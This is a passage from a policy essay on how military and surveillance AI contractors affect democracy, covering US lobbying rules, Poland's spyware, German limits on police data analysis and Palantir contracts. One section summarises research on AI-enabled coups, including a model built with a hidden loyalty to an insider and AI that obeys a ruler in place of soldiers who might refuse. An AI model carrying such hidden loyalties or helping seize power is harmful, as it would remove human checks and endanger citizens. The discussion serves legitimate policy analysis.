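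Friedberg's explanation is persuasive but hard to separate from others. In a review that mostly agrees with him, Domin (2002) also mentions the country's favourable geography and relative lack of military threats. Distrusting the army is less risky for a country with an ocean on either side. To separate these causes, researchers would need to study a country with equally strong suspicion of the state but a hostile army on its border.

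The Cold War counts against the idea that powerful contractors are enough to undermine a democracy. The big arms companies had factories in many legislators' districts, hired retired officers and lobbied throughout the period. Yet V-Dem's index for the United States rose by more than a quarter of a point between 1965 and 2015, from a level about as low as that of 2025.

Much of that rise came from the civil rights movement, and those gains could have hidden some harm done by contractors. The government also spied on its critics in the 1960s and early 1970s, when the FBI and the Army kept files on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. These abuses happened without a large private surveillance industry, and Congress eventually checked them by investigating in the mid-1970s and passing new limits on domestic surveillance.

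The same suspicion of government may give less protection now. It led Americans to resist a state with many employees and high taxes, but a government that relies on software can be both small and intrusive. DOGE, for example, cut the federal workforce while seeking access to more federal data. A voter who mainly dislikes bureaucracy might welcome the cuts and pay less attention to who can access the data.

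### Could AI replace the people who might refuse?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, some soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, which gave legislators time to reach parliament and vote the declaration down. If machines could have done this work, the soldiers' reluctance would not have mattered.

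Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, developed this argument in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. They describe several ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would serve that person after the military adopted it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone trying to stop them.

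An illegal operation that needs fewer people tends to be less likely to be exposed by someone who refuses to help. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing in a way that exposes the operation, and they all decide independently. If the operation needs 2,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 500 million. If it needs only 20, the chance is 82 per cent. The figures of 2,000 and 20 come from the comparison between Maven and the Iraq war targeting team, but the 1 per cent is invented, and real people influence one another, so one refusal may lead to many more or none.

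Contractors would have an unusual role in a coup that relied on AI, because a company that trains a model partly determines which orders it will follow. A tank manufacturer has no such control over a tank's crew. The AI company's staff might also be the only people able to detect a hidden loyalty in the model. The supplier's terms, and the government's demand for models that rarely refuse, therefore matter more politically than the terms of an ordinary weapons contract.

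*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that recent progress has made the danger of such coups more immediate. It predicts that other companies, and eventually open models, will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, which could let a smaller group attack important digital systems at a well-chosen moment. The argument is reasonable, but disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. If the abilities spread widely, the authorities and the opposition will also have them, so it will be harder for one group to rely on exclusive access.

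No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The argument is a forecast, and the American decline in 2025 didn't follow this pattern. Members of Congress chose to give way, and human agents made the arrests. But the argument does make the Cold War less reassuring about weapons that don't need a willing crew, because democracies survived powerful arms companies when every weapon still needed one.

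### What comparisons between countries can show

Sweden has a large arms industry for its size, and its score on V-Dem's index is among the three highest in the world. V-Dem also counts 44 democracies and autocracies that were becoming more authoritarian in 2025, including Croatia, Slovenia and several with hardly any arms industry. An influential arms industry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for authoritarian drift. It could still make drift more likely, as smoking makes cancer more likely even though some smokers never get it.

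Researchers testing whether contractor influence makes democracies more authoritarian have to account for causation running in both directions. The economist Johannes Blum did this in a study of military spending in 110 countries between 1972 and 2013. He found that countries that became democratic reduced defence spending, as a share of the economy, by about a tenth. A country may democratise because a war has ended, which would lower spending anyway, so he used democratic change in the surrounding region as an instrumental variable. The estimated reduction then roughly doubled.

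This supports the idea that rulers who face fewer checks spend more on their armed forces. The instrument is open to objection, because a wave of democracy in a region may also make neighbours less threatening and so reduce the need for weapons. The study covers countries leaving dictatorship, and the effect may not be the same when an old democracy slowly becomes less democratic. It measures total defence spending, most of which goes on salaries and ordinary equipment, and its figures do not separate purchases from private contractors from those from state factories.

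There is much less evidence on how spending or arms companies affect democracy than on the reverse. The closest is the international study of surveillance AI by Beraja and colleagues, which found no clear decline in the mature democracies that bought the technology.

*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a newer comparison of countries posted on the forum LessWrong, cannot settle the question. It scores 27 countries on how much AI endangers their democracies, using 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of democracy. It includes the general indicators so that authoritarian states score worse than democracies with the same AI. That makes sense for a warning system, but it means the score would be associated with authoritarian rule even if AI had no effect.

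A better study would measure contractors' influence separately from military spending, for example by counting former officials on companies' payrolls in 30 democracies over 20 years. It could then test whether democratic checks weakened more in the countries where that influence had grown. Most countries disclose far less about lobbying than the United States does, which is probably one reason nobody has done such a study.

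### Poland's spyware

An elected government in Poland used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against its opponents. Pegasus can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. It is not an AI weapon, but it raises the same question about checks on those who use it.

Nord and colleagues date Poland's democratic decline from 2015, when the nationalist Law and Justice party won power. The country's anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus in 2017, partly with money from a fund for victims of crime. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, later found that somebody had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, mostly while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. State television broadcast altered versions of his text messages. Law and Justice kept its majority in the lower house that October.

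Four years later, Law and Justice lost power. It won the most votes in the October 2023 election, which had record turnout, but a coalition led by Donald Tusk had the majority in parliament. The new government opened investigations, and in 2024 the prosecutor general reported that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people over six years. Some of them may have been legitimate suspects.

Spyware was therefore not enough to keep Law and Justice in office. The opposition could still campaign, independent media reported the hacking, and the government accepted the result. Pegasus may have helped the party in 2019, but nobody can tell how many votes the stolen messages changed. State television, which the party controlled, reached far more people and probably mattered more.

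The episode, an attempt at a control loop without a spending loop, is also evidence that surveillance abuses do not depend on contractors' political influence. Law and Justice had its own reasons to spy on Brejza, and it could buy the tools from a foreign company that employed no voters, ran no factories and made no campaign donations in Poland.

Something similar happened in Mauritius. Nord and colleagues report that its government censored the media and was caught wiretapping, then lost the 2024 election, after which the country became a democracy again. But in both Poland and Mauritius, the spying became public and the government lost power. A government that stays in power through surveillance can also keep the evidence secret, so the known cases may make democracies look more resilient than they are.

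Recovery can also be slow. Poland's score in 2025 was still below its 2015 level, because the Tusk government has struggled to undo some of the changes Law and Justice made to public institutions. Nord and colleagues find that countries have reversed about 70 per cent of the declines in the current worldwide wave, often around the first election after the decline began.

### The four links in democracies

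The evidence from democracies is much stronger for some links than for others.

| Link | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts increase companies' influence | Suggestive | Contractors' lobbying has grown, but nobody has compared companies that narrowly won and narrowly lost a contract |
| Influence increases purchases | Supported for who wins contracts, untested for total spending | Connected companies win somewhat more work, in studies that predate most military AI |
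| Purchases weaken checks on rulers | Suggestive | There are documented abuses in the United States and Poland, but no measured effect on a whole country |
| Weaker checks increase purchases | Untested for AI | Blum's result is about defence spending as a whole, and the Chinese evidence is about unrest in an autocracy |

The effect of weaker oversight on AI purchases deserves more attention than it gets. In January 2025 Trump removed 18 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in government departments. Freedom House also reports that the administration tried to install or dismiss officials at bodies over which it had little clear authority, including the Government Accountability Office (GAO). With fewer auditors, officials could find it easier to buy AI that doesn't work or that breaks the law. Researchers could test this by comparing purchases at departments that lost their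 inspector general with those at departments that did not.

Some evidence also suggests that contractor influence can weaken democratic checks directly, without going through procurement. Musk funded Trump's campaign and then helped him remove constraints on the executive. But Musk is only one case, and he had several sources of power. Poland's government removed similar constraints without a contractor's help. In the United States, the evidence points to Trump and his party as the main cause of democratic decline. Some contractors helped them, and many more sold to whoever was in charge.

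## Which rules limit contractors' influence and the use of their tools, and do they work?

A three-star general who retires from the US Army may not lobby the Pentagon for two years. Other US rules restrict how agencies handle personal data or require contractors to justify their prices. Each rule addresses only part of the problem. Privacy laws, for example, can limit how ICE searches a database but do not determine who wins the contract to build it, and the lobbying ban has no effect on the searches.

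### Waiting periods for former officials

Serving officials must stay out of particular decisions that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. Michael Obadal, for example, promised to forfeit his remaining Anduril shares and to step aside from most matters affecting the company's finances, according to Toh and Ayoub. Former officials may not represent anyone before their old agency on matters they worked on. For one to two years after leaving, senior officials may not represent anyone there on any subject.

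Congress added a stricter rule for the Pentagon in section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for 2018. It bans three- and four-star officers and their civilian equivalents from lobbying the department for two years, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain the Pentagon Swamp*. The ban lasts one year for one- and two-star officers.

The ban leaves a large gap. Levine, Barna and colleagues (2024) reviewed it at Congress's request in *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. They explain that section 1045 also restricts behind-the-scenes help with lobbying, but that the Pentagon applies this part only when the lobbying is aimed at other agencies. A retired general can therefore tell a drone company whom to approach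 in the Army and what to say, as long as she does not approach them herself.

Levine and colleagues found that well under 1 per cent of retired senior officials were registered lobbyists for the 100 largest contractors. The lobbying ban may be working, or former officials may be selling their influence as advice instead. About two thirds of the retired officials worked for employers that were neither top-100 contractors nor nonprofits, including small consulting firms.

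A waiting period may help, because connections lose value as old colleagues move on. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator earned less once the senator left office. Levine and colleagues also think longer waits probably reduce improper influence, but they argue this from logic and did not measure it.

Enforcement relies heavily on the companies. When contractors bid for work, they must state that their employees comply with several of the post-employment rules, but in 2021 the Pentagon had not considered adding the new lobbying ban to that statement, according to GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*. The Pentagon agreed to look into it, and GAO found that it had improved its training and its written advice to departing officials. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1990) found that, under an earlier law, contractors had not reported some of the former officials they employed. The Justice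 Department can also decline to prosecute, as it did in a case that an inspector general referred to it, according to HSToday.

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen section 1045, which restricts lobbying by former defence officials. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* reports that the two-year ban would cover only the service or office where the official worked, so a retired Army general could lobby the Navy immediately. The proposal would also end the restriction on behind-the-scenes help with lobbying. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster* reports that it would end the one-year lobbying ban for one- and two-star officers too. Congress had not decided when Responsible Statecraft reported the request. A similar request failed in 2020.

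The Pentagon argues that the present limits may deprive it of former officials' expertise. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute calls this a "cop-out" and points out that people already get round waiting periods by "consulting". This is a good argument against shortening the ban, but it also suggests that the existing ban is weak. Levine and colleagues thought the restriction on behind-the-scenes work was badly designed, and suggested that Congress could drop it and clarify the wording while keeping the two-year wait.

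### Rules on buying

Levine and colleagues were not very worried about the effects of repealing section 1045, because other rules help the Pentagon to negotiate at arm's length, particularly competitive bidding and the right of losing companies to protest. But both protections are weaker for OTs, which Pete Hegseth made a default for buying software almost a year after the study appeared in April 2024. The study's conclusion therefore applies less to AI than to most of what the Pentagon buys.

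The rules on prices have been getting weaker for decades. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a contractor that faces too little competition must certify its cost data, and the government can reclaim money if the data were wrong. The law originally covered contracts above $100,000, but Congress had raised the threshold to $10 million by 2025. Toh and Ayoub report that the parts supplier TransDigm avoided certification on 95 per cent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits. They want to lower the threshold to $750,000. A lower threshold would have little effect on AI purchases unless Congress also narrowed the exemptions for commercial products and nontraditional contractors.

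Disclosure would be easier to fix. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish every unclassified OT, including which companies do the work and how much each receives. Public databases have gaps even for ordinary contracts, because the record of a purchase through a reseller may not name the product's manufacturer. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had also removed some contracts from the databases in 2024 and 2025, including ones for drone and satellite surveillance. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed listing could reveal intelligence methods, but a short unclassified summary would usually be enough to show who was paid.

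Independent testing has the clearest record of finding problems. In 2021 the Air Force tested a target-recognition system and found that it correctly detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time, because its developers had trained it on footage from a different angle. Toh and Ayoub also cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time in good conditions, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers. The software has probably improved since then, but outsiders need new test results to know by how much.

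Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, which oversees 268 weapons systems, may shift some testing to suppliers. Scale AI, which sells language models to the Pentagon, is also helping to develop the framework for testing them, and industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software. Suppliers know their products well and should test them, but they have a reason to choose easy tests.

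A separate rule requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever required this review, and in 2023 it would not say whether that was still true. Since 2025 it has had to tell Congress when it waives the review, so legislators can at least question those waivers.

Data rights, such as ownership of the connections between a platform and its databases, reduce vendor lock-in because they let the government credibly threaten to switch suppliers. The F-35 fighter shows what can happen without them. The Pentagon left maintenance to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, early in the programme and has struggled to control repair costs ever since. Officials can negotiate for these rights without a new law, but they have to do so before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

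### Privacy law and purchased data

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies can often buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant. An agency that wants to know who attended a protest would have to persuade a judge to get the phone company's records, but a broker may sell it a month of location data for the whole district.

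The bipartisan Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need legal authority to obtain. The House passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate did not, and Toh and Ayoub were still urging Congress to adopt such a law in March 2026. The intelligence agencies have their own policy on purchased data, in which they acknowledge the risk to privacy but leave the decision largely to themselves.

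The Privacy Act of 1974 should in principle protect the observers in Maine, because it bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But it exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement, and an agency can try to use that exemption by describing watching an arrest as interference. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers spying on foreign powers and their agents, and Toh and Ayoub want Congress to consider how it should apply to training and using AI.

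The main rules for AI in national security come from a memorandum that President Biden issued in 2024. Agencies must assess and test "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a terrorist. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these steps if they would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and can renew the waiver every year. Agencies do not have to report their compliance to Congress. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still deciding how to change the memorandum.

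Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act would require the Pentagon to send Congress annual assessments of the risks of AI weapons. These reports would not stop anyone from using a weapon, but a later administration could not cancel a statute as easily as a memorandum.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets stricter requirements, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight, for riskier systems. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. Governments insisted on this exclusion partly because national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

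The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an intelligence service and a city police force buy the same data platform, the Act can apply to the police force's use but not the intelligence service's. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police data-analysis tools will usually count as high-risk. The Act could therefore restrict how police use a military product on residents, but it does little about surveillance kept within intelligence agencies. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to that surveillance.

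### Germany's limits on police data analysis

Hesse was the first German state to buy Palantir's Gotham, and its police used their version, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that part of Hesse's law on automated analysis and a similar provision in Hamburg were unconstitutional. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) contains the court's reasoning.

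The judges started from the right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say in how others use their data. They found that automated analysis interferes with this right in two ways. The police reuse data collected for another purpose, and the analysis can produce new knowledge that was in none of the original files, up to a nearly full profile of a person. Rules about reuse are therefore not always enough, even if the police obtained each record lawfully.

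The judges accepted that analysis can help to prevent serious crime and did not ban it. Instead they set requirements that become stricter as the analysis reveals more:

| What the law lets police do | When they may do it |
|---|---|
| Analyse almost any data by almost any method | Only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, from an identifiable danger |
| Use narrower data or simpler methods | To prevent fairly serious crimes if there is an identifiable danger, or on less evidence if the interests at stake are especially important |
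| Learn no more than they realistically could by slower manual searches | When the ordinary limits on reusing the data allow it |

An identifiable danger means, roughly, that known facts point to a specific threat. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed analysis to prevent crimes without requiring such a danger, and had put almost no limits on the data or methods. The judges considered everything the laws would permit, including self-learning AI, even though unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible. This matters for any law on AI because a power that seems harmless now may become harmful within five years as software improves.

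Under the strictest standard, an official could not use such a platform to find the members of Maria Ruiz's tenants' union just because they held meetings. The police could use it to look for a member if they had evidence that the person was planning an arson attack.

The ruling immediately voided Hamburg's provision, which the city's police had never used. It gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to write a new law. In the meantime, Hesse's police had to explain each analysis in writing and leave out data from the most intrusive sources, such as bugged homes and undercover informants.

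The judgment did not reduce demand for the software. On the day it was issued, Bavaria's interior minister announced plans for a law to authorise his state's own Palantir system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of similar federal and state laws, two of which already face constitutional complaints. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026) says that legislators have made surprisingly little use of the limits the judges suggested, especially limits on which data to include.

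Botta (2026) goes further in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, arguing that the intrusion begins before any search, when police merge the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. He considers the new laws unconstitutional because they don't say how long the data may stay there. It is unclear whether the judges would agree, because their 2023 ruling covered the analysis of the data, not the merging that precedes it.

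Four states now have contracts with Palantir, and one of them is leaving:

| State | What it has bought |
|---|---|
| Hesse | Still uses Palantir |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Palantir until October 2027, for €39 million over the whole contract, then the German company Celonis for up to seven years |
| Bavaria | Palantir until April 2027, with options to extend by a year up to four times |
| Baden-Württemberg | Palantir until 2030, for €25 million |

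Most of the figures and dates come from *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026), and those for Bavaria come from the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Celonis won a Europe-wide competition in November 2026, and the state's interior ministry says its software, Lens, will cost less than Palantir's. This is good evidence that a police force can escape vendor lock-in if its contract has an end date and the force leaves time for the handover, which is 11 months here. *Polizeisoftware in NRW* (Schmalenberg) reports that Palantir has criticised the decision and warned of security risks. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but nobody will know how well Lens works for these police until they use it.

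The other states show how hard it can be to leave Palantir. Bavaria also wants to become more independent, but says it cannot give up Palantir's analysis until a German or European alternative is ready. It expects to need at least one extension. Baden-Württemberg is looking for a replacement while still preparing to switch on Palantir's system by the end of 2026, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg*.

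A German supplier may reduce the risk that a foreign government gets access to the data, but it does not protect a witness whose name appears in a search. Monroy quotes Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digital Society as saying that the "core problem is automated data processing", whoever provides it.

### Switzerland's refusals

Swiss federal agencies turned Palantir down at least nine times, according to Techdirt's *Palantir Sues Swiss Magazine*. The magazine *Republik* reported this in December 2025, drawing on 59 freedom of information requests. The agencies' reasons included control over their data, possible damage to their reputation and, for some, having no need for the product. An internal army report warned that US intelligence agencies might gain access to sensitive military data and that Switzerland would come to depend on an American supplier.

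The army's experts thought it was unclear who would have access to the data and decided that this was reason enough to refuse, although they had not caught anyone taking any. Palantir says its customers control their own data. One of its managers confirmed to Swissinfo that the company had offered its products to various Swiss agencies "so far without success", and said it was still open to working with them.

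Palantir then went to court over the coverage, relying on a Swiss rule that lets people publish a reply when the media make factual claims about them. It did not ask for damages or allege defamation. The company told heise online that it respects press freedom and that such replies give the public "balanced information".

In June 2026 Zurich's commercial court rejected 22 of Palantir's 23 requests to have replies printed in the magazine *Republik*. Swissinfo's *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine* reports that the judges considered most of the disputed passages to be interpretation, opinion or other people's allegations, which do not give a right of reply. They also thought many of the proposed replies were more like self-promotion than corrections. The court granted one request, so *Republik* had to print Palantir's denial that it originally developed its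 Foundry software for American counter-insurgency operations in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The court ordered Palantir to pay 95 per cent of the SFr9,000 court costs, plus SFr9,900 towards the magazine's legal expenses. These sums are trivial for Palantir, but defending such a case can be a serious burden for a small magazine. The International Press Institute's *Switzerland* welcomed the ruling as a limit on using the right of reply against investigative journalism. The case drew far more attention to the refusals, which may discourage other companies from bringing similar cases.

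Switzerland did all this without a special law on contractors' influence. Its officials were free to refuse the software, its freedom of information law let journalists find out why they did, and a court protected most of the journalists' reporting. Elsewhere, elected politicians can also block purchases. Swissinfo reports that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, vetoed a £50 million contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police. Nobody has compared results in the countries or cities that refused the software with those of similar forces that bought it, so it is not known whether they are better off without it.

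### What would tighter rules cost?

Critics of tighter rules expect slower purchases, fewer suppliers and a loss of expertise. The evidence for slower purchases is reasonable but limited. OTs are probably faster to sign than standard contracts, so returning to standard contracts would cause some delay. Publishing the agreement after signing it should cause hardly any.

Some evidence also supports the fear of losing suppliers, since AI companies told Bowne that standard contracts put them off. The paperwork for cost data is probably a smaller obstacle than companies suggest, because the government can reimburse them for it and nontraditional contractors are exempt. Stricter post-employment rules might hurt small companies more than large ones. Levine and colleagues' interviewees thought the big contractors would manage without former officials, but many newcomers might never work out how to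 sell to the Pentagon without their help.

Levine and colleagues found no consistent evidence that Congress's changes to the rules affected how long senior officers and civilians stayed. They warn that the data could miss a real loss of expertise, because the number of senior posts is more or less fixed and the totals would look the same if the best officers retired early and weaker ones replaced them. Their interviews gave only weak evidence that officers retire early to avoid the longer ban, but stronger evidence that the rules discourage outside experts from taking senior or specialised civilian jobs.

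Many of those interviewed were former officials, who would benefit from fewer restrictions on their own work, so their accounts deserve some caution. The finding about recruitment is still plausible, and it matters for AI because the Pentagon needs people who could earn more elsewhere. It is a stronger argument for simplifying the rules than for weakening them. To work out whether section 1045 covers a conversation, a former official has to understand four categories of forbidden contact and 19 exceptions, and know the other person's appointment status.

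### Who enforces the rules against the government?

Many American safeguards depend on the executive branch to restrain itself. They work tolerably well when an agency wants to catch a dishonest contractor, but badly when the agency's own leaders want the purchase or the surveillance.

| Safeguard | Who applies it | How the executive could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest rules | The official's agency and the Justice Department | Grant waivers or decline to prosecute |
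| Weapons testing | An office inside the Pentagon | Cut its staff, as Hegseth did |
| The 2024 rules on national security AI | Each agency's chief AI officer | Waive or rewrite them |
| Inspectors general | Watchdogs inside departments | Remove them, as Trump did |
| Privacy statutes | Courts, when somebody sues | Delay, withhold evidence or disobey |
| Spending limits and GAO audits | Congress | Withhold records, or rely on a friendly majority |

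Congress tried to protect inspectors general by requiring the president to give it 30 days' notice and reasons before removing one. The safeguard failed in January 2025, when Trump removed inspectors general without giving either. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law in the eight cases before her, but she did not give the inspectors their jobs back.

Courts have been the most effective check on how agencies use these tools. Judges stopped the sharing of Medicaid data and ruled against the rebuilt SAVE system. But courts are slow, and they can act only after somebody discovers the harm and sues. Hesse's police had used their powers for several years before the constitutional court ruled. Toh and Ayoub write that American courts almost never examine how the government conducts wars or covert surveillance, where much of this technology is used.

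Legislatures can act earlier, because they control the money and can set conditions before an agency buys anything, but they need to understand what they are paying for. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, argues that German ministers cannot properly answer to parliament for software whose workings neither side knows well enough. Congress has the same problem. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Toh and Ayoub think the loss of such expertise has left legislators relying on advice from the industry they are supposed to regulate. Toh and Ayoub propose a new science and technology staff for Congress that could question both the Pentagon and its suppliers.
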